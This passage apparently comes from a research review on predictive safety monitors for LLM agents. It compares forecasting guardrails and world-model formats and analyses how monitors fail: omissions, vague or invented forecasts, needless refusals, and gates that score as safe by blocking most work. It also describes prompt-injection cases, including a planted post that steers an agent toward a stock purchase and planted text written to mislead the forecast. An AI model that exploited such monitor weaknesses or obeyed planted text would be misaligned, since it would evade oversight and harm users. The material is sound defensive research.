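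Results also depend on which model makes the forecast. Across six predictors on OS-Harm, policy compliance ranged from 92% to 99% and task completion from 19% to 38%. With the worst predictor, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no monitor. Chen and colleagues find that weaker models often treat reasonable exploration as dangerous. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,400 forecasts from larger models, which gave 94% compliance and 23% completion. Those forecasts came from OS-Harm itself, so the result does not show how the model would perform on new tasks. With the best-documented predictor, Qwen3-Max, SafePred nearly doubled token use and tripled average latency.

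### Tool replies, whole runs and vectors

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the monitor on the server that supplies an agent's tools. Before a tool runs, a language model writes the reply it expects from the tool, then classifies the resulting state as safe, critical or unsafe. The monitor blocks the action if the predicted state is unsafe. A state is critical if nothing has gone wrong yet but one of the available tools could cause harm. In that case, the monitor lets the action run and hides that tool at the next step. For example, after an agent creates a cryptocurrency account, the monitor hides the email tool so that the agent can't send out the private key.

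Hiding a tool is less disruptive than ending the task. On 144 simulated tool-use tasks, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 42% to 99%, while its completion rate fell only from 25% to 22%. However, SafeMCP's training data used tools from the same simulated environment. On Agent-SafetyBench, which was not in the training data, the average safety score rose from 31% to 78%. SafeMCP also saved money because agents made fewer calls to an expensive model. Removing the training stage that teaches prediction made the monitor less safe, but that stage also teaches it to identify future unsafe steps, so the result doesn't show how much forecasting alone contributes.

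*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to forecast the rest of the run instead of only the next state. The model writes three to six sentences about what the agent will probably do and what will result. In a second call, the same model judges the instruction, the history and this summary together. The model therefore has to predict the agent's later choices as well as the effects of its current action.

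In training, each summary earns a reward of

r = 0.5 · similarity + 0.5 · usefulness

Similarity measures how well the summary matches what happened next in the recorded run. Usefulness is the average score of eight verdicts the model reaches after reading the summary. A summary with a similarity of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.5 earns 0.7, while one with a similarity of 0.7 and a usefulness of 0.9 earns 0.8.

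The experiments vary the forecast and the reward. The table gives the average rate of successful attacks on three benchmarks and the share of harmless tasks completed on one of them.

| Version | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| No forecast at run time | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| No forecasting in training | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Summary of the true future | 5.2% | 68.0% |
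| Reward for similarity only | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Reward for usefulness only | 12.9% | 39.2% |

This is better evidence for forecasting than SeerGuard or SafePred provides. Dropping the forecast at run time could hurt just because the model was trained with one, but the version trained without forecasting did even worse. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. A perfect forecast would have reduced attack success by only two more points, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the judgment.

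The low score for similarity alone supports *DreamGuard*'s argument against forecasting first and judging separately (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A forecast can match the future well and still lack the detail that reveals the danger. DreamGuard therefore predicts a latent vector and trains it on safety labels. A language model converts the agent's steps into vectors, and a small recurrent network updates a fixed-size memory and predicts the next state. One classifier scores immediate danger, and another scores danger that builds up over several steps.

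They compared DreamGuard with SafePred on recorded runs from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged, DreamGuard | Unsafe runs flagged, SafePred | Safe runs flagged, DreamGuard | Safe runs flagged, SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 37.0% | 3.7% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 33.5% | 29.4% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 37.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 14.7% | 9.8% | 30.8% |

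DreamGuard caught far more unsafe runs than SafePred and took about 25 milliseconds per call, compared with 7 to 19 seconds. But DreamGuard had an advantage on SafetyDrift, because its training data came from that benchmark. SafePred had fewer false alarms on two benchmarks, and it also advises the agent, which can't help on recorded runs. In a separate experiment on ASSE-Security, scoring the predicted state instead of the current one cut DreamGuard's false alarm rate from 25% to 10%, so the forecast was useful.

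### How a sentence goes wrong

The most serious failure is omission, because a forecast can be true and still leave out the harm. Xiong and colleagues describe an agent that sets up a lighting tool for a video game and later plans to update the graphics driver to train a model. The forecast "The new driver is installed" would be correct but would omit that the update breaks the lighting tool. To include this, the predictor needs the earlier setup in its input. Their model receives at most 6,000 characters of history, and SafePred's receives only the last seven steps, so the relevant step may be missing when a run is long.

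The instructions to the predictor can also lead to omissions. SafePred's prompt mostly emphasizes observable changes to the screen. For the share-link click, a model could follow that part of the prompt and still report only that a "link copied" message will appear.

Vague wording causes a related problem. "The sharing settings are updated" is true whether a folder becomes public or stays open only to the team. If the predictor writes this sentence in both cases, a judge that receives only the sentence can't tell them apart. Xiong and colleagues try to prevent vagueness by requiring the predictor to give exact tool names and each message's content and recipient. They also forbid words such as "harmful", so that the forecast contains facts instead of a verdict.

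A predictor can also invent an outcome. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent has to email a door's access history to a property manager named Jason, and it searches the guest list for that name. The predictor can't look at the list, so it makes up a reply with two clearly distinct Jasons and classifies the state as safe. The real list contains several similar records with unclear email addresses. SafeMCP catches the problem one step later, when the agent tries to send the history to one of those addresses. If the search itself had caused the harm, the later check would have come too late.

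A predictor can also cause refusals by inventing steps the agent did not propose. In one SafePred case, an agent proposed commands that ended by running a script with administrator rights, which brings up a password prompt. The predictor forecast that the agent would then type "password", although the listed commands included no such step. It may have inferred this from the agent's reasoning. The refusal did no damage because the agent then waited for the user to enter the password, but in another task it could have blocked a good action.

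Text on the screen can mislead the predictor too, since it reads the same screen as the agent. In a test of SeerGuard, a post in a photo app contained an instruction to buy 100 NVIDIA shares, and the agent moved to open a stock-trading app. Qwen3-VL without the safety training accepted the action, apparently treating the post as a request from the user, while SeerGuard's trained model refused it. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred's main failures occur when it treats planted text as a generic warning and misjudges the risk. An attacker could also target the forecast, for example by writing "only your team can open this link" beside the button. If the predictor repeats this claim, the judge receives false evidence, and a judge that uses the same model as the predictor provides no independent check.

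### Readable text and testable fields

People can understand a forecast in plain language without special training. If a monitor blocks the share-link click because "anyone with the link could read the contract drafts", the user can check the folder's setting and correct a mistake. An engineer reviewing refusals can also see whether the forecast or the judgment was wrong, which is much harder with a latent vector.

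A program can't easily check the predicted sentence because the same outcome can be described in many ways. Xiong and colleagues use another model to estimate whether the forecast and a summary of what actually happened support each other. Checking support in both directions can catch events that the forecast invented as well as events it left out. But that model can also be wrong, and its score may give a minor mismatch the same weight as a failure to predict a data leak.

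Exact records are easier to check than outcomes described in natural language. Wang and colleagues compared automated scoring with human judgments on two benchmarks. On AgentHarm, the scoring uses a checklist of tool calls and their arguments, and people agreed with it in all 40 sampled cases. On ToolEmu, a language model judges whether the outcome was safe and helpful. People agreed with it 98% of the time on safety and 88% on helpfulness, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.66 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

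SafePred already uses fixed fields for parts of its answer, including the identifiers of violated policies. A program can read these identifiers, but it can't tell whether the model chose the right ones, because the predicted change is still free text. Moving the fields into the forecast itself would make more of it testable. For the share-link click, the predictor could fill in a form like the audit entry shown earlier, with an "unknown" option and a free-text field added:

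| Field | Predicted value |
|---|---|
| Object | contract drafts folder |
| Property | link access |
| Value before | team |
| Value after | anyone, team or unknown |
| Other effects | free text |

A program can then block the click when the value is "anyone" and prompt the user when it is "unknown". An omission shows up as an empty field. If the action runs, the program can compare the prediction with the permission log and count errors for each field. The prediction can still be wrong, since a model that lacks information about the button's effect may still write "team".

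A monitor can also map the outcome to predicates by asking the model fixed questions, such as "Can someone outside the company open this folder after the click?" A shield or a simple rule can use the answers directly, but accuracy is still a problem. On a test of yes-or-no questions about the next phone screen, SeerGuard's model was right 76% of the time, compared with 83% for people and 50% for guessing. If a verdict depended on three such answers with independent errors, all three would be right only 44% of the time.

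Fixed questions, like any set of predicates, miss hazards that nobody anticipated. The "other effects" field can describe them, for example by warning that the folder also contains a colleague's medical letter, but a person or another language model still has to read the field.

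## Text, code and images compared on the same app transitions

SeerGuard forecasts in sentences and WAtcher in pictures, but they also use different models, training data and tasks, so their results can't show which format works better. A fair comparison would change only the format. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, came close to this with phone apps. They used the same recorded transitions to train world models to predict the next screen in four formats, then used the forecasts to help the same agents choose actions.

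### Four formats for one screen

Suppose a phone agent taps "share link". The world model can predict the result as:

- change text, which describes only what is different, such as a new "link copied" banner
- full text, which describes the whole next screen, including the parts that stay the same
- code, an HTML page that a browser renders as a picture of the next screen, with sharp text but no photographs
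- a generated image, which a diffusion model produces directly as a screenshot

Change descriptions averaged 122 tokens (words or parts of words), full descriptions 368, and pages of code 5,361.

The data came from recordings of Android phones. Filtering cut about 263,000 recorded steps to about 80,000. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro wrote both descriptions and the code for each remaining step. Xu and colleagues kept one source, GUI-Odyssey, out of training to test the trained models on unfamiliar material.

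The researchers filtered the steps by showing Gemini 3 Flash the screens before and after each one and asking for five guesses at the action. They dropped the step if no guess matched the real action. This removes recording errors, but it probably also removes steps with surprising results, which a safety monitor most needs to learn from.

Language models graded the text forecasts for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Change text scored 12.5 out of 15 and full text scored 8.1. On a separate 100-point scale, code scored 85 and generated images scored 63. The grades predicted usefulness poorly, since full text later helped one agent more than change text did.

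### Results on recorded steps

In the main experiments, the agent proposes three actions, the world model predicts the screen that would follow each, and a judge (another language-model call) picks one of the actions. On recorded steps, the choice counts as correct if it matches the recorded action in both type and details. The table gives the percentage of correct steps. "No forecast" means the agent chose among its three proposals without a world model, and "ceiling" is the share of steps where at least one proposal was correct.

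| Agent | One proposal | No forecast | Change text | Full text | Code | Image | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B | 64.4 | 62.7 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.6 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.8 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Largest Qwen3-VL | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.4 | 50.4 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 71.6 | 55.2 | 71.6 |
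| GPT-5.4 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 70.5 | 75.2 |

For the first four agents, text and code forecasts changed accuracy by at most about one point, and generated images lowered it by up to 4.6 points. Code helped the other two agents much more. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing when it chose without a forecast, but came within half a point of its ceiling with code.

Gemini 3 Flash's 25-point gain is less trustworthy. Its accuracy with code equals the ceiling to two decimal places on all three parts of the test, which would require the judge to pick a right action whenever one is available. The match could be a copying error.

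Generated images did badly mainly because the diffusion model can't write legible text. Its pictures scored 82 out of 100 on one measure of general resemblance to the real screen, but only 32 on whether buttons and text were in the right places, where code scored 79. Each image took 40 denoising steps, or about a minute and a half. At that speed, checking three proposals one after another at each of 12 agent steps would take 54 minutes.

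### A forecast needs a good reader

Part of code's advantage with GPT-5.4 probably comes from how well the judge reads rendered screens. Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent and changing the judge. When Gemini replaced Qwen as the judge, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.1% with code and from 56.5% to 59.7% with full text, but only from 56.7% to 56.9% with change text. A better judge can get more from a detailed forecast, while a short list of changes may contain little more for it to use.

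A judge that misreads forecasts can also seem cautious. When Gemini 3 Flash judged text forecasts, it often gave high scores to "wait". With change text, the share of steps with the right type of action fell from 77% to 64%, though overall accuracy rose because the judge corrected many badly aimed taps. A safety monitor with the same bias could refuse actions needlessly.

Text forecasts are also weaker when there are many actions to compare. Accuracy kept rising with code forecasts as the agent proposed up to 16 actions, but not with text, because the predicted descriptions became hard to tell apart. A safety monitor has the same problem when its forecasts are vague.

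### Results in live apps

The ranking changed on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps that run in a phone emulator. The agent's choices determine what happens next, and a program checks whether the phone ends up in the right state. Gemini 3 Flash judged the proposals for every agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with M3A, a fairly simple agent framework. Xu and colleagues did not test generated images on this benchmark.

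| Agent | No world model | Change text | Full text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.08 | 44.61 | 39.01 | 40.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.86 | 53.23 | 52.16 | 49.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.57 | 66.59 | 67.89 | 53.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.03 | 63.79 | 60.34 | 58.62 |

Every agent did better with change text than with code. With Gemini 3 Flash, code used about 217,000 tokens per task, 3.8 times as many as change text, and took almost three times as long. The agent's success rate on hard tasks fell from 25% to 11% with code and rose to 36% with change text. Small differences in the table mean little because one task is worth 0.9 points and there are no error bars.

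The table is better evidence about the formats than about whether forecasting helps. The unaided agent proposes one action, while the agents with forecasts propose three and use a judge, and no online run used the judge without forecasts. Xu and colleagues report that the judge's own predictions were often more accurate than the world model's, so some of the gain probably comes from the judge.

Even the comparison of formats isn't perfectly fair, because the judge's instructions differ. For code, the judge is told that unreasonable elements in the predicted screen likely indicate a failure, whereas for text it is told to treat an unrealistic forecast as unreliable evidence. A glitch in the rendered page could therefore count against a good action.

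Every tested format lowered the task completion rate of a stronger framework, Mobile-Agent-v3.5, which plans and reviews its own work. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it completed 57.2% of tasks without a world model, 55.2% with change text, 51.9% with full text and 51.1% with code. In one task, the agent correctly pressed the same button several times, but the world model predicted that nothing would change, so the judge concluded that the agent was stuck.

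In another case, two of the three proposals were the same tap, meant to close a dialog. The world model predicted that the dialog would stay open after one and close after the other, and the judge scored them −0.8 and 0.9. If a safety monitor had relied on these scores, chance would have decided whether it refused the tap.

### Why code did worse in live apps

Xu and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to unfamiliar apps. AndroidWorld's screens were absent from the training data. To predict the next screen as code, the model has to generate every part of a screen it may never have encountered, while a text description of the change can omit most of that screen.

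*Code2World* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier model that also predicts HTML, offers some support for this. It was tested on familiar data and on GUI-Odyssey. Its score for whether the predicted screen was a sensible result of the action barely changed, from 94 to 93, but its score for the position of buttons and text fell from 71 to 55, and its layout score from 70 to 50. On GUI-Odyssey, the model still predicted roughly what would happen but got more of the page's details wrong.

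Unfamiliar apps are probably not the whole explanation. In the recorded-step test, GPT-5.4 with code was right on 74.2% of steps in the unseen-app split and 74.8% in the familiar one, and code was the best format on both. Live tasks also differ in that they involve a lot of typing, which the code model handles badly. When an agent renamed an audio file, for example, the predicted screens contained garbled mixtures of the old and new names. Long pages can also exceed the model's output limit, and a page that is cut off may not render.

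Code forecasts also tend to simplify screens. One rendered account page left out most of its settings, including the notification switches. This could be serious for a safety monitor, because it can't detect that a tap has changed a switch if the forecast leaves the switch out. Text describing the change can also omit the harm.

### Other code, sketch and latent models

Success rates can be compared only within a study, because the same agent can score differently in different studies, even on the same benchmark. Qwen3-VL-8B with M3A completed 40.1% of AndroidWorld tasks in Xu and colleagues' study but 27.7% in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Yu and colleagues compare the widest range of methods, and each agent proposes actions in the same way for all of them. Their image model is a diffusion model of the kind Xu and colleagues used.

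| Agent | No world model | Code2World | Generated image | Latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 54.5% | 56.3% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15.2% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.7% | 28.6% | 33.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.0% | 43.8% | 38.4% | 46.4% |

The latent model did best with every agent. It took 141 seconds per task with GPT-5.6, compared with 371 for Code2World and 2,320 for generated images. But it makes no forecast while the agent is running. During training, the network learns both to pick the right action and to predict a vector for the next screen. Yu and colleagues then remove the part that predicts the vector, and the rest of the network scores the proposed actions directly.

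Most of the improvement came from learning to score actions. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a scorer trained without prediction raised success from 27.7% to 36.4%, and adding prediction to the training raised it to 40.2%. The design makes a poor safety monitor as it stands. It produces no forecast for a person to inspect or for a program to compare with what happened. It also skips the scorer when the agent is confident in a single action, so a confidently wrong agent would go unchecked.

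Code2World did much better in its own paper's tests, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on AndroidWorld from 41.4% to 50.9%. Newer agents may have less to gain from it, and methods often do worse in a competitor's experiments than in their creators' own.

A second code model, gWorld, comes with a useful control that the online tests above lack. In *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, Koh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without forecasts on recorded steps, with three proposals that always included the correct action:

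| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 62.3% | 44.2% |
| Judge without forecasts | 52.5% | 55.8% |
| Judge with forecasts from untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5% | 45.4% |
| Judge with forecasts from gWorld 8B | 69.9% | 67.2% |

This is good evidence that an accurate code forecast adds something a judge can't supply by itself. A bad forecast can be worse than none, since the untrained model's predictions made both judges less accurate.

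Koh and colleagues also found that image generators often copy the current screen with minor edits. These copies score well on visual similarity because many taps change only a small part of the screen. In a safety monitor, such a copy would in effect predict that nothing happens, which is the forecast most likely to let a harmful action through. Yu and colleagues found that Code2World's mistakes tend to be believable pages that the action doesn't lead to, which may be harder for a judge to catch.

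gWorld's reported time per forecast is 0.55 seconds for the smaller version and 1.3 seconds for the larger, on four H200 processors. These times seem to come from dividing the length of a page by the system's total output per second across many requests. A monitor would probably wait longer for a single forecast, but still far less than for a diffusion image.

*MobileDreamer* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) predicts a text sketch of the next screen, which lists each element's type, text and position. Its training loss doesn't penalize the model for listing the right elements in a different order. With an M3A-style agent, the sketches raised GPT-4o's success rate on AndroidWorld from 39.4% to 45.1%.

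A sketch has fixed fields that a program can check, but those fields describe what is on the screen, not who can open a folder. The forecasts also missed 29% of the elements on the real next screen, even though a prediction counted as correct if either its position or its text was close enough.

### An experiment that would measure safety

These experiments all measure how well agents choose actions and complete tasks, not how much harm is prevented. AndroidWorld checks whether the agent finished the task but not whether it damaged anything else. In the four-format study, the judge is also instructed to assess progress and to prefer "invalid" for detours without clear necessity. An agent could therefore lose points for opening the sharing dialog to check a folder's permission. Tapping "share link" straight away could score well even if the tap was correctly forecast to let anyone open the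 drafts.

The results provide some evidence about cost, legibility and prediction errors, which matter to any monitor. But they don't show which format keeps the information that safety depends on, and the maze experiment showed that a description can be good enough for a task and still omit a hazard. Researchers could test this by keeping the shared data and the live phone but changing most of the rest of the setup.

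The first change is to include enough harmful transitions. Suppose one format misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 20%. Detecting that difference at the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power) takes about 200 harmful cases per format, or possibly fewer if every format is tested on the same cases. If one action in 200 is harmful, researchers would need about 40,000 ordinary recorded actions to find that many, so they would need to stage the harm on emulators with fake accounts. The 150 high-risk tasks used to test SeerGuard are a reasonable start, but testing a monitor requires a label for each action, not just each task.

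Many of these cases should have side effects that the next screen doesn't show, so their labels would have to come from permission records and database logs, like those in World of Workflows. The best cases are pairs in which the same tap leads to the same screen but makes a folder public in only one of the two. In some pairs, an earlier screen should reveal the difference, so a model that retains earlier screens could predict it. In others, nothing available to the monitor should reveal it. No format can make these pairs predictable, so a monitor that appears to predict them is probably exploiting a flaw in the test.

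All four formats in the study describe a screen, so the experiment also needs a fifth format that lists changed records, such as "link access: team → anyone". The world models should learn from the same logs, and no filter should remove transitions just because their results are surprising.

The judge should get the same question about harm and the same amount of training for every format. It should be tested on each format under three conditions: with no forecast, with the predicted next state and with the true next state shown in that format. If the judge misses a harm even with the true state, either the format leaves out the evidence of harm or the judge can't read that evidence. If it catches the harm with the true state but not with the prediction, the world model is at fault.

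Researchers should then compare the monitors at equal false-refusal rates. Suppose a monitor using change text catches 90% of harmful taps and refuses 20% of harmless ones, while a monitor using code catches 80% and refuses 5%. Moving either monitor's threshold could reduce one error while increasing the other, so these figures don't show which format is better. A fair test would set the thresholds so that both monitors refuse 5% of harmless taps, then count the harmful taps each misses. Conformal calibration can set both thresholds, this time from harmless examples, which are plentiful.

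The last stage should use live agents in apps that none of the models has trained on, with the thresholds unchanged. Because agents try other routes after a refusal, researchers should count harmful outcomes per task as well as missed actions, and set the same limit on retries for every format. They should also measure the false-refusal rate again. If it rises from 5% to 20% with code but stays near 5% with change text, a lower miss rate for code may only mean that its monitor is refusing more actions overall.

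## Whether the forecast changes the decision

The format of a forecast matters only if the forecast affects what the agent does. A guardrail can make an agent safer without useful forecasts, for example by blocking so many actions that little can go wrong, or by making the agent reconsider. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They varied how much control the forecast had over the agent, measured how often it was right, and then replaced it with nonsense to see whether the safety gains disappeared.

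### Advice and enforcement

The study compares three settings: no forecast, optional advice, and an enforced gate. With optional advice, the agent decides whether to query the world model. The enforced gate checks every eligible action and any replacement for a blocked one. The forecasts follow SafePred's design, and in the main runs the same language model serves as both agent and world model.

The digital tasks come from HarnessAudit, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) present in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. Its 210 workflows cover areas such as finance, healthcare and office work. Each specifies which tools and records an agent may use and what information it may pass on, and hidden logs record every breach. The safety adherence score starts at 100 and loses points for breaches, more for serious ones. Task completion is also scored out of 100, with partial credit.

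Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the household environment, *IS-Bench*, from 161 simulated chores with 388 hazards. The simulator checks each precaution when it matters, so an agent fails if it puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards. Safe success is the share of scored runs in which the agent finishes the chore and passes every safety check that applies.

For Qwen3.5-27B, workflow safety was 76.81 with no forecast, 73.40 with advice and 85.10 with enforcement. Other agents had less favorable results:

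| Agent | Setting | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household safe success | Household task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Enforced | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | No forecast | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4% | 96.2% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0% | 96.8% |
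| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Enforced | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No forecast | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9% | 96.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Enforced | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | No forecast | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Enforced | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0% | 94.0% |

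Enforcement raised workflow safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It lowered task completion by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 points for GPT-5.6-Terra, while the other two lost little or nothing. Advice had no consistent effect across agents.

Zhao and colleagues also paired Qwen with two other world models and measured a separate no-forecast baseline for each. The three baselines were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. This spread gives a rough idea of the noise, so a difference of two points means little. Enforcement still helped with the other two world models, but only by 2.7 and 3.7 points. Advice lowered Qwen's safety by 3.4 to 5.9 points with all three world models, which is harder to attribute to chance.

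The household results may be mostly noise. When advice was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for any, so forecasts can't have caused its safe success rate to fall from 27.5% to 22.0%. Gemini's rate rose from 20.4% to 33.0% under enforcement, but those percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs and 31 in 94. The number of safe successes hardly changed, so whether Gemini improved depends on why 63 fewer runs were scored under enforcement.

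On the workflows, enforcement also used 6.31 times as many tokens as no forecast, or about 850,000 per task, and on the chores it used 3.15 times as many. Each check repeats the history and the rules, and each refusal adds another round of planning.

### High accuracy, missed harm

The results may be uneven because the forecasts were wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs. Each model received the history, a candidate action, and safety rules or guidance, then predicted whether the action would break a rule and, if so, which one.

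When harm is rare, accuracy can even rank predictors in the wrong order. Suppose 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful:

| Predictor | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Accuracy | Share of harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% |
| Cautious about alarms | 8 | 12 | 97.6% | 40% |
| Quick to raise alarms | 18 | 60 | 93.8% | 90% |

The least accurate predictor is by far the most useful to a monitor if users can tolerate 60 false alarms. In the recorded runs, too, some models caught risks more reliably than more accurate ones did.

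A predictor can also correctly flag a case as risky but give the wrong reason, which matters because the agent uses the feedback to revise its action. Zhao and colleagues took every case that either the labels or the predictor marked as risky and counted how often the two agreed on at least one broken rule. Agreement was often low, especially on household tasks when the predictor had only general safety guidance or rules extracted from other examples.

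Several models also caught far fewer risks at longer horizons. Horizon 1 is the proposed action, and horizon 6 is the fifth action after it. To forecast a violation that far ahead, a model has to predict both what the agent will choose to do and what each action will cause. The decline therefore comes partly from the difficulty of predicting the agent's choices, whereas in explicit physical models it comes only from accumulating errors. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, caught a fairly steady share of risks across horizons when it predicted directly.

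In direct prediction, the model judges the action at the chosen horizon in one go, while in step-by-step prediction it first writes out what happens in between and bases its judgment on that. Neither method was consistently better. With the full rules at horizon 6, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate step by step but caught fewer of the risks, and for a monitor the added accuracy doesn't make up for the missed risks.

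### Replacing the forecast with nonsense

To test whether the content of a forecast matters, Zhao and colleagues kept the enforced check and altered the feedback. In four versions, they kept the original risk judgment but removed the explanation, garbled its key words, or replaced it with unrelated text or padding. In a fifth, they reversed the risk judgment, so the gate blocked actions that the world model rated safe and admitted those it rated risky. They also replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox copy.

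The table gives workflow safety, followed by task completion:

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Inverted forecasts gave every agent a higher safety score than real forecasts did. Gemini scored a perfect 100 but finished almost none of its tasks, presumably because the gate was blocking most ordinary actions. Liu and colleagues found that breaches rise with the number of actions an agent executes, so a guardrail that blocks enough actions can score well on this measure even if its forecasts are backwards.

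When the feedback was irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score was 88.6, 3.5 points higher than with normal feedback. The gate still had the original risk judgment, so this shows only that the safety gain didn't depend on the explanation. Zhao and colleagues go too far in counting it as evidence that safety gains can survive corrupted predictions. The explanation did help Qwen finish its work, since completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9 without it. An agent that gets a refusal without a reason has to guess at an acceptable alternative.

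HarnessAudit's overall score multiplies safety by a weighted sum that is mostly task completion, so it doesn't reward inactivity. A simplified version, safety times completion, gives Qwen 64 out of 100 with no forecast, 70 with normal forecasts, 64 with irrelevant text and 12 with inverted forecasts. By this measure, replacing the forecasts with irrelevant text removes the guardrail's benefit.

The agents also responded differently when Zhao and colleagues removed, garbled or replaced the explanation. GLM became safer but completed fewer tasks, much as Qwen did with irrelevant text. Gemini became less safe and completed fewer tasks, so the content of the feedback did improve its safety.

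A higher safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail's predictions are accurate. The gain might come instead from the refusals, the rules in the monitor's prompt or the second look at each action. Lu and colleagues used no world model and only told household agents to list the risks before planning. This improved safety by 9.3% on average and reduced task success by 9.4%.

To credit the forecast itself, researchers need to test the same judge without a forecast, as in the experiment proposed earlier. They also need to test a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random, to measure the effect of refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues' study has neither control. The safety results that Chen and colleagues report for SafePred are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the forecasts contributed.

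### Correct steps, unsafe runs

The sandbox removes prediction error for a single step because the monitor checks what the action did in a copy of the environment. Qwen's safety was still only 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, so wrong one-step forecasts were probably not its main problem. For Gemini, the sandbox raised safety by 10 points over ordinary forecasts, with no loss of completion. This suggests that better forecasts can help some agents a lot, although Zhao and colleagues emphasize the violations that remained.

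Violations can remain because an action can pass a one-step test and still lead to a breach later, as in the stove example. Some breaches may also fall under HarnessAudit's audit rules, which stay hidden until the run ends.

A run with ordinary forecasts shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent an unsafe action. An agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the pour, with feedback to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the strip in the simulator has no working switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's output still included the live strip, but its risk score was now 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the pour even though the danger had not changed. A fixed rule against pouring next to a live power strip would have blocked both attempts.

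### Agents and judges that don't use forecasts well

When a forecast is only advice, many agents don't ask for it. In Zhao and colleagues' workflows, agents asked at least once in 25% to 47% of runs, compared with 0% to 16% in the chores. After asking about a workflow action, they changed their next action about 90% of the time, but the recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections was at most 20%. Some agents treated a low risk score as approval. One drafted a compliance report and asked about it before filing. The world model found no violations, and the agent filed the report unchanged, but the audit recorded a breach of an access rule.

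Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, even though the forecasts were essentially perfect. Nine models could try out moves in a copy of their environment, in tasks ranging from grid puzzles to simulated robot arms. GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of tasks and Llama-4-Maverick in nearly all of them. Access to the copy lowered average success for six models, raised it slightly for two and left one unchanged. Llama-4-Maverick's success fell from 35% to 27%. Forcing agents to simulate before acting made the results even worse, and many agents kept replanning without making progress.

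These are old models, and GPT-5 did improve from 77% to 89% on one of the puzzles. Newer agents may handle simulation better, but GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice about the chores, which suggests that agents still tend not to ask.

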